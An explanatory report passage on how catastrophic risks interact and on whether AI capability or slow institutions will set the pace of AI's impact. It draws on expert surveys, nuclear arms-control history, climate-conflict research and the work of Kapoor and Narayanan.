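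The 2024 survey's figures give an idea of how much such a link could add. If an economic crisis raised the chance of an invasion of Taiwan from 25 to 30 percent, the chance of nuclear catastrophe would rise from 5 to about 5.4 percent. That increase is roughly three times the effect of doubling the chance of a mistaken launch. But if the crisis itself had only a 10 percent chance, this route would add just 0.04 percentage points to the chance of nuclear catastrophe. The true effect may be even smaller. Williams and colleagues warn that these conditional forecasts do not measure cause and effect, since an invasion would partly be a sign that relations had already become more dangerous.

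War can damage the economy much more directly, by raising energy prices. After Arab producers cut oil supplies during the 1973 Middle East war, the price of oil roughly quadrupled, which contributed to a worldwide recession. War can also raise emissions for a time, as when high gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 led Germany to bring coal plants back into use.

Climate damage has so far been a weaker cause of war. In a 2019 study led by Katharine Mach, researchers with opposing views estimated that climate had influenced 3 to 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty and weak governments mattered more. A thousandth of a degree of warming from data centres would hardly change that risk.

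One catastrophe can sometimes reduce the danger from another. Emissions from burning fuel fell by about 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would also slow AI development and delay some of the risks that depend on better models.

### Whether AI or people will set the pace

Some people think AI will improve faster than governments and companies can adapt. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Science, 2024) argues that systems that can act and pursue goals on their own may soon massively amplify AI's impact, and that there is no consensus on how to manage the risks. Progress could speed up further if AI did more of the research that improves AI. In the 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt.

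The history of arms control supports this argument. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990. The treaty banning all nuclear tests dates from 1996 and has never taken effect. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought that six policies together, including a secure crisis line between all nuclear states, would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. But the median expert gave each policy at most a 20 percent chance of being adopted by governments soon.

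Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society profoundly. They disagree about the speed of that change, which they think will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years. This continues the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

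Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That result could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their argument about organisations depends less on this result, because even an excellent AI researcher cannot make a hospital finish a five-year trial in a week.

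They want to reform slow institutions rather than treat their slowness as a reason to relax. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They doubt that making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough, because they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

Slow adoption protects against some dangers more than others. It limits mass job loss, because a company has to reorganise before it can replace most of its staff, and it limits emissions, because power stations take time to build. It offers much less protection against a bad intelligence report, since one analyst with a chatbot was enough to start the incident with the Chinese ship. Slow organisations make the danger from cyberattacks worse, because criminals can adopt a new model faster than banks can install fixes. The experts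 in the 2026 survey expected reported American losses from cybercrime to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. The extra $24 billion would be a large loss for the victims but far too small to threaten the financial system.

Governments can sometimes act quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working within months. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic had already released both, and the order appears to be why European institutions lost access.
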